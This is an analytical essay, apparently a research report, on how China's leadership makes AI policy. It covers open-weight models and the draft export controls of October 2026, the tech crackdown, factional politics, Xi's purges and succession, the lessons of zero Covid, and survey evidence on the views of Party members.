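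Xi has complained about this kind of waste himself. At a conference on cities in July 2025, he questioned why provinces kept choosing the same few projects in AI, computing power and electric cars (Engadget, *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI*). A month later, an official of the planning commission promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" (Fortune, 2025). Xi returned to the subject on 20 January 2026 before provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School (Cao, 2026, *Good start for new five-year plan stressed*, in the official China Daily). He told them that "we must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once" (translated in Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech*). By then many data centres in China stood idle, and there had been reports of a national plan to sell off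 the surplus computing power.

Leaders who follow results would give this sort of warning. But the provinces had rushed in largely in response to Beijing's enthusiasm, and Xi had to repeat the warning within six months. Provincial leaders' incentives help explain why. After visiting the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A new data centre helps with several of these for a year or two, even if nobody uses it. Xi was also correcting how officials carried out the policy, not the policy itself, and in the same speech he called AI an "epoch-making" transformation.

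### Open models and the draft export controls

Many Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) of their best models. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. American companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest models secret.

The Chinese government has had practical reasons to allow open release. Yoon argued in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, a Financial Times commentary from March 2025, that it lets foreign developers improve Chinese models at their own expense and undercuts the prices of American companies. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it brings Chinese start-ups investors and talent. Open release also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many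 customers, who can instead run the models on their own machines.

By some measures the policy has worked very well. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites an industry ministry count of more than 10 billion downloads. It also reports that Chinese models had led weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, for 29 weeks in a row.

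But openness also makes the models available to attackers. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that a regulatory shift might be near. According to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, Reuters then reported that the Commerce Ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, including to open models. Yet Xi publicly encouraged open source that month, and Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) concluded that he would not abandon it while it was drawing other countries to Chinese technology.

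Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. He offered three explanations: the labs had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general ban. The draft that followed on 16 October supports the last of these. It covers 23 AI technologies, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, sets out the details. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

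- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, as the weights are also known
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on "important data". This is a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy.

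Technology that is already public, for instance through open-source release, would be exempt. Other exports involving open models could qualify for automatic licences, and foreigners could go on using Chinese models through apps and websites. The main uncertainty is how the rules would treat the act of making private weights public. If the government could require a licence for that step, it could stop a release without banning open models in general. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, sees the proposal as a reminder that Beijing could shut off the supply, although it isn't doing so now.

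Companies have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI weakened the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them in November 2026, and that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship model without releasing the weights. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons, since lab leaders in Shanghai had described keeping its earlier models closed as a business decision.

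Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the policy DeepSeek published on 3 December, which sets a formal procedure for opening its models. Before opening any model, the company tests it without the safeguards on its own servers, because those aren't included with the weights. If the model is weaker than the best open model in a given area of risk, DeepSeek can release it after a normal assessment. If it matches or beats the best open model, it needs further analysis and the approval of an internal committee. If it reaches the level of the world's strongest models, DeepSeek can release it only if the assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety.

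Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely than fear of dissidents to make the government tighten control now. He doubts that dissidents are the reason because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need very expensive hardware. But he noted in August that American and British government testers still rated the offensive cyber abilities of Chinese models well below those of the best models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The Commerce Ministry published its draft the same month, citing attacks on infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control among its reasons.

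The results view predicts that the leadership will partly restrict open models as they become more capable and are actually misused. But open models are an easy case for this view, because Marxism has no position on whether a company should publish its weights, so the leadership can follow the evidence without giving up any doctrine. Private ownership is a much harder case, because doctrine and economic growth can require opposite policies.

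### The crackdown on technology companies

In November 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale in history. The following month the Politburo called for an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital". In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its dominant position. In July the internet regulator opened a security investigation into Didi, a ride-hailing company, two days after it listed in New York. The same month the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. In August Xi chaired a meeting on common prosperity, and Tencent and Alibaba each committed 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, to the programme.

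The losses were large. By common estimates, Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, and Alibaba's shares fell by roughly three-quarters between October 2020 and March 2022. New Oriental, one of the biggest tutoring companies, dismissed about 60,000 people.

The retreat was gradual. On 16 March 2022, after a collapse in share prices, Vice Premier Liu He's financial committee promised that regulators would soon finish the "rectification" of the big internet platforms, and the Politburo repeated the message in April. Regulators still fined Didi about $1.2 billion that July. In December the Party's main economic conference urged platform companies to lead development, create jobs and compete abroad. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about $1 billion, which was widely taken to mark the end of the campaign. On 17 February 2025 Xi met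 leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, and assured them that private business had a bright future.

Someone who thinks doctrine guides the leadership will point to the leaders' choice of targets and the losses they accepted. The leaders attacked "capital" by name, tied the campaign to common prosperity and wiped out most of the profitable tutoring industry in a single summer. They took their harshest measures in July 2021, when technology shares had already been falling for months. A government that cared mainly about growth would be unlikely to have treated the tutoring companies this way.

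A pragmatic reading starts from the problems regulators cited. Ant held only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged, so banks would have carried most of the losses in a crisis. Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites, and Didi held detailed data on the movements of Chinese citizens. Tutoring fees burdened families at a time when the government wanted more births. With growth at 8.4 percent in 2021, it looked safe to deal with these problems all at once, and the leaders began to retreat in 2022, when growth was faltering.

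The pragmatic reading better explains why the campaign ended. Leaders acting on a Marxist objection to private capital would have had as much reason to continue in 2023 as in 2021, because the companies were still privately owned and their founders were still very rich. But the doctrinal reading better explains the campaign's severity, and the retreat is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The slump of 2022 came largely from pandemic lockdowns and a property crisis, so the leaders may have needed the technology companies again without concluding that the crackdown had been a mistake, and they officially described it as completed rather than abandoned.

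The leaders gave up the part of the campaign that was hurting growth but kept much of the control it had given them. Companies must still register their algorithms, and Singer and Sheehan note that state bodies had acquired seats on some companies' boards. At the February 2025 meeting, Xi still asked the entrepreneurs to help bring about common prosperity, although little of the redistribution pursued under that slogan had survived.

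### What would count against the results view

In Singer and Sheehan's account, the leaders tighten control again whenever they feel able to. That suggests they want control for its own sake, but want growth because they need it to stay in power. In the debate on the 2023 rules, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan also tied growth to security, arguing for lighter rules with the saying "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The results view can therefore be right about the leadership's methods without showing whether its ends could change.

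Reversals alone aren't enough to support this view either, since even a dogmatic leader may give way once the damage becomes unbearable. The time between the first clear evidence of failure and the change of policy is more informative. The generative AI rules changed in three months. The technology crackdown lasted about a year after investors began to flee, and almost three more years passed before Xi publicly reconciled with the entrepreneurs. The "zero Covid" lockdowns lasted until December 2022, after protests in several cities. In these few cases, the quick correction was to a regulator's draft and the slow ones were to campaigns that Xi had publicly endorsed.

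A government guided by results also needs accurate figures. When youth unemployment reached a record in 2023, the government stopped publishing the number for several months and then changed how it was calculated. The leaders could presumably still see the old series, but officials across the country learned that bad news was unwelcome. If "AI Plus" meets its targets on paper while officials hide its failures out of fear, the leadership could keep a failing policy without being dogmatic.

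Chips could provide a clearer test. Chinese officials have discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip that the United States had approved for sale to China. Yet Graylin heard in Shanghai that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones and that Chinese labs still trained their best models mostly on Nvidia hardware abroad. Officials have a sensible reason to accept losses for some years, because they are protecting a young domestic industry from a supplier that might cut off sales. But if Huawei's chips stay far behind, Chinese labs keep losing ground and officials still refuse available imports, self-reliance will have become a dogma.

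The export controls will test the claim about confidence. Chinese labs were close to the frontier in the summer of 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months, as the United States closed off rented computing power elsewhere in Asia and American companies made their models harder to copy. If Singer and Sheehan are right, the final rules should be milder than the October draft, or at least keep its exemptions for open models. Stricter rules would count against them, unless a serious cyberattack gave the leaders a new reason for caution. A second campaign against private technology companies while both growth and Chinese models were weak would be much stronger evidence against their view.

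## The view that Xi's personal power decides

The Chinese government corrected a regulator's draft AI rules much faster than it ended campaigns that Xi had publicly endorsed, such as the "zero Covid" lockdowns. Some scholars think Chinese policy depends less on doctrine or results than on whether anyone can tell Xi that he is wrong and get him to change course.

People who hold this view call China's system personal rule, meaning that one leader can overrule colleagues and institutions. If they are right, China's approach to advanced AI depends on what Xi, who is 73, understands about the technology and on what his subordinates dare to tell him.

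### How factions worked

Before Xi, many scholars explained Chinese politics through factions, informal groups of officials tied by shared careers, patrons or origins who help one another to advance. The political scientist Cheng Li gave the best-known account. In the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Inner-Party Democracy*, he described a system of "one Party, two factions" that had developed since the late 1990s. No strongman like Mao or Deng was in charge any longer, and two coalitions of almost equal strength shared the top posts.

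Li called one coalition populist. According to Brookings' *One Party, Two Coalitions in China's Politics*, Hu Jintao and his premier, Wen Jiabao, led it. Its core was the *tuanpai*, officials who had risen through the Communist Youth League, and it also included rural leaders, especially from inland provinces. The other coalition, which Li called elitist, had formed around Jiang Zemin and included "princelings" (the children of high officials), Jiang's associates from Shanghai, entrepreneurs and people who had studied abroad. By Li's count in Brookings' *The Powerful Factions Among China's Rulers*, the elitists held five of the nine seats on the Standing Committee before the 2012 congress and the populists held four. Xi came from the elitist coalition and Li Keqiang, the next premier, from the populist one.

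Li did not think the coalitions divided into reformers and hardliners. They checked each other because they were rivals, so each had a reason to point out the other's mistakes and neither could push through a policy the other strongly opposed. But he conceded in Brookings' *Xi All Powerful* that not all analysts accepted his framework. The princelings also never behaved much like a team. Bo Xilai, for example, was the son of a famous revolutionary and one of Xi's most dangerous rivals. He received a life sentence in 2013.

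The ties between individual officials are better documented than the two big camps. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) describes these ties as an exchange. The patron helps his clients win promotions and opportunities to profit from office, and they implicitly agree to fight on his side in struggles within the Party, which are the greatest danger a senior official faces. Neither side can enforce the agreement in court, so it holds only while both expect to gain from it.

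The best-known statistical evidence that such ties matter comes from Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They tested a popular theory that the Party promotes the officials whose provinces grow fastest, which would explain why local governments worked so hard for growth. The theory is difficult to test because the Party doesn't publish a full ranking of its officials. It lists Central Committee alternates by the number of votes they received, but most full members by the number of pen strokes in their surnames. Outsiders therefore know how the alternates rank and that every full member ranks above them, but not how the ordinary full members rank against one another.

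Shih and his co-authors combined these lists with a database of Central Committee members' careers. It covered their education, the growth and tax revenue of provinces they had run, and whether they shared a background such as a home province, school or workplace with a top leader. Their model gives each official *i* an unobserved score:

s_i = β₁(growth) + β₂(revenue) + β₃(ties) + β₄(education) + other terms + chance

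The model then estimates the weights (the β terms) that best fit the known parts of the ranking. Where the order is unknown, it allows for every possible order. If the Party rewarded growth, β₁ should be clearly positive.

Good Authority's *How to Get Ahead in China's Communist Party* quotes a study that found "no evidence that strong growth performance was rewarded with higher party ranks" at any congress in the reform period. Ties to top leaders, education and revenue collection all helped officials win promotion. Revenue collection is also a measure of performance, but top leaders need the revenue themselves.

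This counts against the view that results guide the leadership but doesn't refute it. The study ranks people who had already reached the Central Committee, and growth may have helped them get that far. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* notes stronger evidence at lower levels of government that growth helps officials get promoted. A patron who has worked with someone for years may also know how able that person is, so a promotion through a personal tie isn't always pure favouritism. The data also predate Xi, under whom the factions changed.

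### From rival factions to Xi's followers

After 2012, Xi's anti-corruption campaign brought down powerful people in other networks, including Zhou Yongkang, a retired Standing Committee member who had run the police and courts, and Ling Jihua, Hu Jintao's closest aide. In 2017 it brought down Sun Zhengcai, a Politburo member widely seen as a future leader. At the 2022 congress, Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Standing Committee although both were 67, young enough to stay under the Party's usual convention. Hu Chunhua, a former head of the Youth League and once a possible successor, lost his Politburo seat.

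Xi replaced them with men he had worked with. Li Qiang, now premier, ran his office when Xi was Party chief of Zhejiang province. Cai Qi served under him in Fujian and Zhejiang, and Ding Xuexiang worked for him in Shanghai and then in Beijing.

These men have followers of their own, and analysts now sort senior officials by where their careers crossed with Xi's: Fujian, Zhejiang, Shanghai, or Tsinghua University, where he studied. Unlike Li's coalitions, which had patrons other than the general secretary, these groups all have Xi as their patron. They can compete for his favour and tell him damaging things about one another, but they have nobody to turn to if he makes a mistake.

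The military purge is good evidence for this view because it reached generals with ties to Xi. He Weidong and Miao Hua, purged in 2025, had spent much of their careers in an army group based in Fujian. Zhang Youxia, purged in 2026, had a family tie, as his father and Xi's served together in the civil war. In ChinaTalk's *Xi's Military Meltdown*, Jon Czin, a former China analyst at the CIA, notes that Xi kept Zhang on in 2022 even though Zhang was past retirement age. Czin says Xi began by going after his enemies, and calls the move against Zhang "a qualitative leap".

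In 2025 there were rumours that Zhang had turned against Xi, was removing Xi's protégés from the army and might push Xi aside. Zhang's fall a few months later makes the rumours very unlikely to be true. If two rival camps had been fighting on equal terms, one of them should have survived.

### Why nobody stopped him

Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) offers a historical explanation. Late in life, Mao surrounded himself with people who could not threaten him. Some were veterans of an army whose commander had broken with Mao in the 1930s, which left them dependent on his protection. Others were young propagandists with no following among the generals. This protected Mao but left his chosen heirs weak, and the propagandists were arrested less than a month after he died in 1976.

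Shih argues that the old revolutionaries who then took over made a similar choice. They preferred successors with narrow networks, who would not challenge them after they retired, and gave few of their comrades' children the highest posts. So when Xi, a revolutionary's son with connections in the army, came to power in 2012, the people around him were poorly placed to resist him.

Xi's own appointments follow the same pattern. Li Qiang became premier without having held a post in the central government, so he had few allies in the ministries he was to direct. If Shih is right, Xi wants his deputies to be weak as well as loyal.

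In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), Joseph Torigian, a historian at American University, studies the power struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao. He concludes that the winners had prestige from war and revolution, used damaging material about their rivals' pasts, bent the rules of meetings in their favour, and had soldiers and secret police on their side. This conclusion differs from a trend in political science that he describes in ChinaTalk's *Elite Power Struggles in the CCP*. That trend treats authoritarian regimes as "systems of exchange", in which a leader wins by offering supporters the best mix of jobs and policies.

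For example, in October 1976 Mao's successor Hua Guofeng had security troops arrest the radicals without a vote and told the Politburo afterwards. Deng later pushed Hua out. Deng's war record mattered more than their disagreements about the economy, which in Torigian's account were smaller than official histories claim.

Torigian's cases are about who wins power, so they don't show how the winner will use it. But they suggest that being right about policy gives a Politburo member little protection. Better evidence wouldn't help a member who thought Xi was badly wrong about AI unless he also had prestige and military support, and Xi has been removing generals who might have offered either.

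### How far centralisation has gone

In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to remove the two-term limit on the presidency from the state constitution. The presidency is the weakest of Xi's three main posts. The Party had never set a formal term limit for the other two, general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, and had relied on conventions instead. Under one of these, leaders aged 67 could serve another term but those aged 68 had to retire. In 2022 Xi began a third term as general secretary at 69.

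The Central Committee's fifth plenum, from 26 to 29 October 2026, showed how far the purges had gone since then. It was attended by 279 full members and alternates, down from 315 a year earlier and 364 in July 2024, according to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, which draws on the BBC. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported the lowest turnout since Mao's death in 1976. The plenum confirmed 33 expulsions, including 16 from the armed forces. That brought the total for Xi's third term to 51, compared with 35 in his first term and five in his second.

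The armed forces suffered most. Of the 44 officers who became full members of the Central Committee in 2022, only two still have their seats, according to The Tribune's *Displeased by spotty obedience, Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026). The Party placed Zhang Youxia under investigation in January 2026, and the legislature dismissed him from the military commission in August. The army's newspaper accused him of damaging Xi's authority and hurting combat effectiveness, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). The plenum also expelled two successive directors of the commission's general office, which The Indian Express' *In the name of discipline, Xi has centralised power further* describes as, in effect, Xi's military secretariat.

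Xi could have filled the five empty seats on the commission at the plenum but did not. The Central Committee expelled 24 full members and promoted only ten alternates to replace them. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society wondered in The Tribune's report whether too many of the other alternates had political problems. The only major promotion went to Zhang Shengmin, the military's chief investigator, who became the first person since 1994 to join the Politburo between congresses.

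Less than four weeks later, the purge reached a civilian who mattered for AI. On 24 November, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced that Chen was under investigation for suspected "severe violations of discipline and laws", without giving details. Chen, a former president of Tsinghua University, had made AI and semiconductors priorities for Shanghai. In July he had presided over the opening of the World AI Conference, where Xi spoke. He remains on the Politburo until the Party formally removes him, but in practice it is down to 21 active members, the fewest since 1999, according to Business Standard's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades* (2026).

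Observers disagree about what is driving the purges. Chong Ja Ian of Carnegie China, quoted by Antena 3, thinks the size of the campaign depends on how secure Xi feels, whatever the real level of corruption. In The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*, Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute says the campaign is "less about purging elite rivals" than about building a disciplined system that will outlast individual leaders. Her explanation fits the lower ranks, since the Party disciplined 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026 and almost none of them could have threatened Xi. At the top, Chong's explanation seems more plausible, because a leader who wanted a stronger system would be unlikely to leave the high command almost empty for a year.

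Xi may also believe that only constant purging can save the Party from decay, in which case doctrine partly explains the purges. He has warned since 2012 that corruption could bring down the Party and the state. The Central Committee now calls the Party's "self-reform" one of two answers to the rise and fall of dynasties, the other being oversight by the people. So we can't tell from the purges alone whether Xi acts from conviction or self-protection. Officials can see from them that a personal tie to him won't keep them safe, and Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026) describes a sense of fear among cadres at every level.

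Some observers had thought the plenum might name Xi "People's Leader", a title that would have raised him closer to Mao, but the communique didn't use it. There is little other sign of a limit on his position.

### No successor in sight

The Central Committee has scheduled the next Party congress for the second half of 2027. Analysts widely expect Xi to win a fourth term at the congress, which would keep him in power until 2032, when he will be 79. The Party has begun choosing the 2,360 delegates, and any candidate judged politically unfit will be excluded regardless of other merits, according to HeadTopics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화* (2026).

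Under the old conventions, a likely successor would have joined the Standing Committee by now. Xi himself joined in 2007, five years before he took over. Wu Yu-shan of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, said in September 2026 that no current member qualifies, according to Newtalk's *習近平21大繼續連任 學者：目前未見接班人跡象* (2026). He also noted that Xi had exempted only himself from the retirement age. If the others still retire at that age while Xi stays, his colleagues will be younger and more junior relative to him with every congress. One of Wu's three scenarios for 2027 is a "Brezhnev model", named after the Soviet leader who grew old in office. He thinks it would give China less reason to be tough abroad.

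The promotions of 2026 give some hints about the next generation of leaders. In Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, which relays a *Foreign Policy* article, the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen points to officials born in the 1970s who are becoming governors and ministers. One of them, Zhu Junmin, born in 1972, became acting mayor of Shanghai in September, and some observers saw him as a possible heir. Two months later his superior, Chen, was under investigation. Until then, every Shanghai Party chief appointed after 2006 had reached the Standing Committee, according to IBTimes UK's *Xi's Shanghai Power Pipeline Shaken*.

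Xi has good reason not to name a successor. Officials would immediately start to court the successor, who could become a rival. But without one, Xi's sudden death or illness could lead to the kind of struggle Torigian describes, perhaps while the leadership was facing difficult decisions about advanced AI. The lack of a successor would also concern those who worry that AI might make one man's values permanent, because nobody can say whose values would come after Xi's.

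### Zero Covid and the information problem

Rulers who can punish anyone have trouble finding out what is going on. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler praise him whatever they think, so the more he frightens them, the less he learns from what they say. The distortion grows as reports move up a large bureaucracy. A county official leaves out some of the bad news about a policy, the city official above him leaves out a little more, and the policy seems to be working by the time the report reaches Beijing.

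China's response to Covid-19 is the clearest recent example. In early 2020 strict lockdowns and quarantines stopped the virus while it killed many people elsewhere, and Xi claimed the success as his own and as proof of the system's superiority. By 2022 the Omicron variant spread so easily that the same methods had become enormously expensive. The authorities shut most of Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, for two months, and the Chinese economy barely grew in the second quarter.

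That May, the Standing Committee ordered officials to fight all words and deeds that distorted, doubted or denied the zero-Covid policy. When the head of the World Health Organization said a few days later that the policy was not sustainable, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. At the October congress Xi praised the policy, and Li Qiang, who had overseen the Shanghai lockdown, became the Party's second-ranking leader.

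On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue, and protests broke out in several cities. Two weeks later the government dropped most of the restrictions. It had barely prepared. Local officials had spent their money and staff on testing and quarantine, so only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster shot. Most of the country caught the virus within weeks. The government counted about 60,000 deaths in hospitals between early December and mid-January. Several outside estimates of the total are above one million.

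Much of the damage from zero Covid was impossible to hide from Xi. He could see the growth figures, and videos of hungry people in Shanghai had reached millions of phones. But he probably lacked honest advice about how to end the policy, and the leaders learned something from the protests that their own officials could not tell them. A health official who drew up an exit plan in the summer of 2022 would have had to admit in writing that zero Covid was going to fail, after the Standing Committee had ordered a fight against anyone who doubted it.

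The best explanation for the poor preparation for ending zero-Covid is that Xi had tied himself to the policy and no one around him could safely press for an alternative. Doctrine does little to explain the delay, since nothing in Marxism requires mass testing. Concern for results does not explain it well either, although keeping deaths low was a reasonable aim while old people lacked vaccine protection. The episode also did Xi little political damage. ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023) notes that the reversal led some people to ask whether he was losing his grip, but argues that his gains at the party congress still gave him a strong political base.

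The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that AI is more likely to make this problem worse. AI analysis of millions of messages, camera images and payment records might show a leader what officials who fear for their careers will not tell him. But machine learning finds patterns in the data it receives, and in an autocracy the ruler's own assumptions have already shaped that data.

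Suppose the police believe that people in one district are disloyal. They send more officers there and record more offences. A system trained on those records then rates the district as a greater danger, so the police send even more officers, and each round seems to confirm the original belief. Censorship distorts measures of public opinion in a similar way. If people can't complain online about a policy, a program that measures the public mood from their posts will report that they are content. The leader may trust this report more than an official's because it seems objective.

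The essay, which appeared before ChatGPT, argues that such systems would behave in a certain way but does not test one. The Chinese authorities also collect data that people have less reason to fake, such as electricity use, train journeys and hospital admissions, and a leader who took these data seriously could learn a lot. The danger is greatest for political questions and for any figure that officials know their superiors are watching, such as the usage rates in "AI Plus".

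The purges probably make the problem worse. In an Indian Express column on the plenum, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India warns that when every cadre is busy protecting himself, "errors rarely travel upward". Some errors do reach Xi, though. By January 2026 he knew enough about duplicated AI projects to warn provincial leaders about them. He had not staked his reputation on any particular data centre, so nobody had to fear that reporting empty ones would embarrass him.

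Susan Shirk, a former American diplomat who studies Chinese politics, doubts that sharing power would solve these problems. In *Overreach* (2022), she traces many policies that outsiders associate with Xi, such as assertiveness in the South China Sea and heavy spending on internal security, to the years of collective leadership under Hu Jintao. Each of the nine men on the Standing Committee ran his own area, and they tended not to interfere with one another. The propaganda, security and military bureaucracies could therefore exaggerate threats to claim more money and power, and Hu was too weak to refuse them.

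In Shirk's account, one-man rule has brought a different kind of excess, in which officials compete to show loyalty by carrying out Xi's wishes more harshly than he may have intended. Her argument suggests that China's AI policy would not necessarily become more cautious after Xi. A committee on which the security chief controls surveillance and the propaganda chief controls chatbots, with neither questioning the other, could also go too far. But Hu's system did make it easier for leaders to drop a policy, because no single leader had staked his reputation on all of them.

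### What Xi leaves to others

Xi is very powerful, but he doesn't have time to read every draft standard for AI models. Political scientists have long argued that Chinese policy takes shape through bargaining among ministries and provinces. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described this bargaining in the 1980s, and the system became known as "fragmented authoritarianism".

Such bargaining has left many traces in AI regulation. The internet regulator alone published the draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, but seven agencies issued the final version in July, including the planning commission and the ministries for science and industry. The draft had required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final rules asked them to take effective measures to improve accuracy, which is more feasible. Cities also act before the national government. Shenzhen and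 Shanghai passed regulations to promote the AI industry in 2022, while China still has no general AI law.

Successful companies have shaped AI policy. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and wasn't one of the state's chosen champions, but officials embraced it once its models were famous. Provinces have shaped policy by building data centres that Xi later complained about. Personnel changes don't seem to stop work on AI. Li Lecheng left the industry ministry in September 2026 to run a province, but the ministry's plans for AI in factories went ahead.

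In a speech in January 2026, Xi attacked "hypocritical" officials who seem to comply with his orders but "resist inwardly", according to Blick (2026). His complaint suggests that some officials still don't do as he wishes, even after he has spent 13 years in power and with hundreds of thousands of punishments a year. Some of what he calls resistance may be useful, as when a local official quietly declines to carry out a harmful order.

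Xi's personal power explains some parts of AI policy much better than others. He has publicly committed himself to Chinese-made chips, to the Party's control over what people read online, and to spreading AI through the economy. Officials can argue about how to reach these goals, but it would be dangerous to argue that the goals are wrong. They can argue more freely, and evidence and lobbying can still change the outcome, on questions where he has not taken a detailed position, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how strict a licence should be, or which ministry should issue it.

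Open models may be moving from the issues that officials and companies bargain over to those on which Xi has taken a side. The draft export controls are still being bargained over, but Xi has publicly backed sharing AI models. If a serious attack using a Chinese open model gave the ministries good reason to restrict releases, they would have to contradict him or find a way to present the restriction as his idea. A quick change in policy would show that advice still reaches him on matters where he has taken a side. If officials waited for him to speak first while the attacks continued, AI policy would have the same weakness as zero Covid.

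## Are Party members more or less dogmatic than the public?

Xi Jinping's advisers and potential successors began as ordinary Party members. Members swear an oath to the Party and study its doctrine, so one might expect them, and the leaders who rise from their ranks, to be more dogmatic than the public.

*Enlightened One-Party Rule?* (Ji and Jiang 2020), the largest comparison so far, found that Party members were more liberal than the public. It used seven national surveys with more than 80,000 respondents. On average, members were more supportive of equal treatment of men and women, checks and balances on political power, and learning from foreign ideas. This was true both of members who worked in government and of those with other jobs.

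Ji and Jiang argue that some authoritarian parties came to power to modernise a poor country. A party with that aim needs engineers, teachers and managers, who tend to hold modern views wherever they live. Many political scientists had instead assumed that authoritarian parties attract authoritarian-minded people.

### How many answers become one scale

A survey may contain a dozen questions about politics, and a simple average would treat them all as equally informative. Ji and Jiang used item response theory, a method that exam designers developed because some questions separate strong students from weak ones much better than others. For a question with two possible answers, the usual model is:

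P(person i gives the liberal answer to question j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_j θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the person's position on the scale, with higher numbers for more liberal people. The difficulty, b_j, is higher when people are generally reluctant to give the liberal answer. The discrimination, a_j, measures how sharply the question separates liberals from conservatives. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the answers.

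Suppose a question about independent courts has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0. Someone one unit to the liberal side of the average would give the liberal answer 88 percent of the time, and someone one unit to the conservative side would give it 12 percent of the time. If a question about land ownership had a discrimination of only 0.2, the figures would be 55 and 45 percent, so the answer would reveal little about either person. The model therefore gives the question about courts much more weight.

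Whether Party members appear more or less dogmatic than the public depends on the survey questions used, and a single score can hide differences in people's views. In the dissertation *Ideology and Public Opinion in China*, Wu found that the people who knew the most about politics were the least likely to hold views that fit on a single ideological scale.

### The effect of education

The Party recruits educated people, and educated people in most countries are more liberal on average. So members could differ from the public even if the Party did not influence their views.

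In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of Party members and 20 percent of the public have degrees, and 60 percent of graduates and 40 percent of non-graduates hold liberal views, whether or not they belong to the Party. Then 52 percent of members hold liberal views (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), compared with 44 percent of the public (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40). The difference in education produces this eight-point gap even though membership has changed nobody's views.

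Ji and Jiang estimate that selection, mainly by education, explains about three-quarters of the gap between members and non-members. They attribute part of the rest to socialisation, meaning the Party's influence on people after they join. This influence was strongest among older and less educated members and much weaker among young graduates. For an older farmer or factory worker, joining the Party may have meant hearing for the first time that women should have the same rights as men.

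Selection and socialisation are hard to separate, because some members got their degrees after they joined. From the 1980s the Party pressed middle-aged members to improve their qualifications if they wanted official posts. Controlling for education therefore removes part of the Party's own influence along with the effect of recruitment. People who apply to join may also differ from other graduates in ways that questionnaires don't record, such as ambition.

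The best-known study of Chinese political opinion fits the idea that education matters a great deal. Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu built a sample of 10,000 from the nearly 500,000 people who completed a popular 50-question online quiz between January 2012 and December 2014. According to SCCEI's *Is there a Political “Left” or “Right” in China?*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, opinions varied along three lines: authoritarian or democratic institutions, state control and traditional values or markets and less traditional values, and strong or weak nationalism. Richer, urban and better educated people tended to favour markets and democratic reform and to be less nationalist, while poorer and less educated people leaned the other way. People's answers were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the questions a month or a year later, so respondents were not just answering at random.

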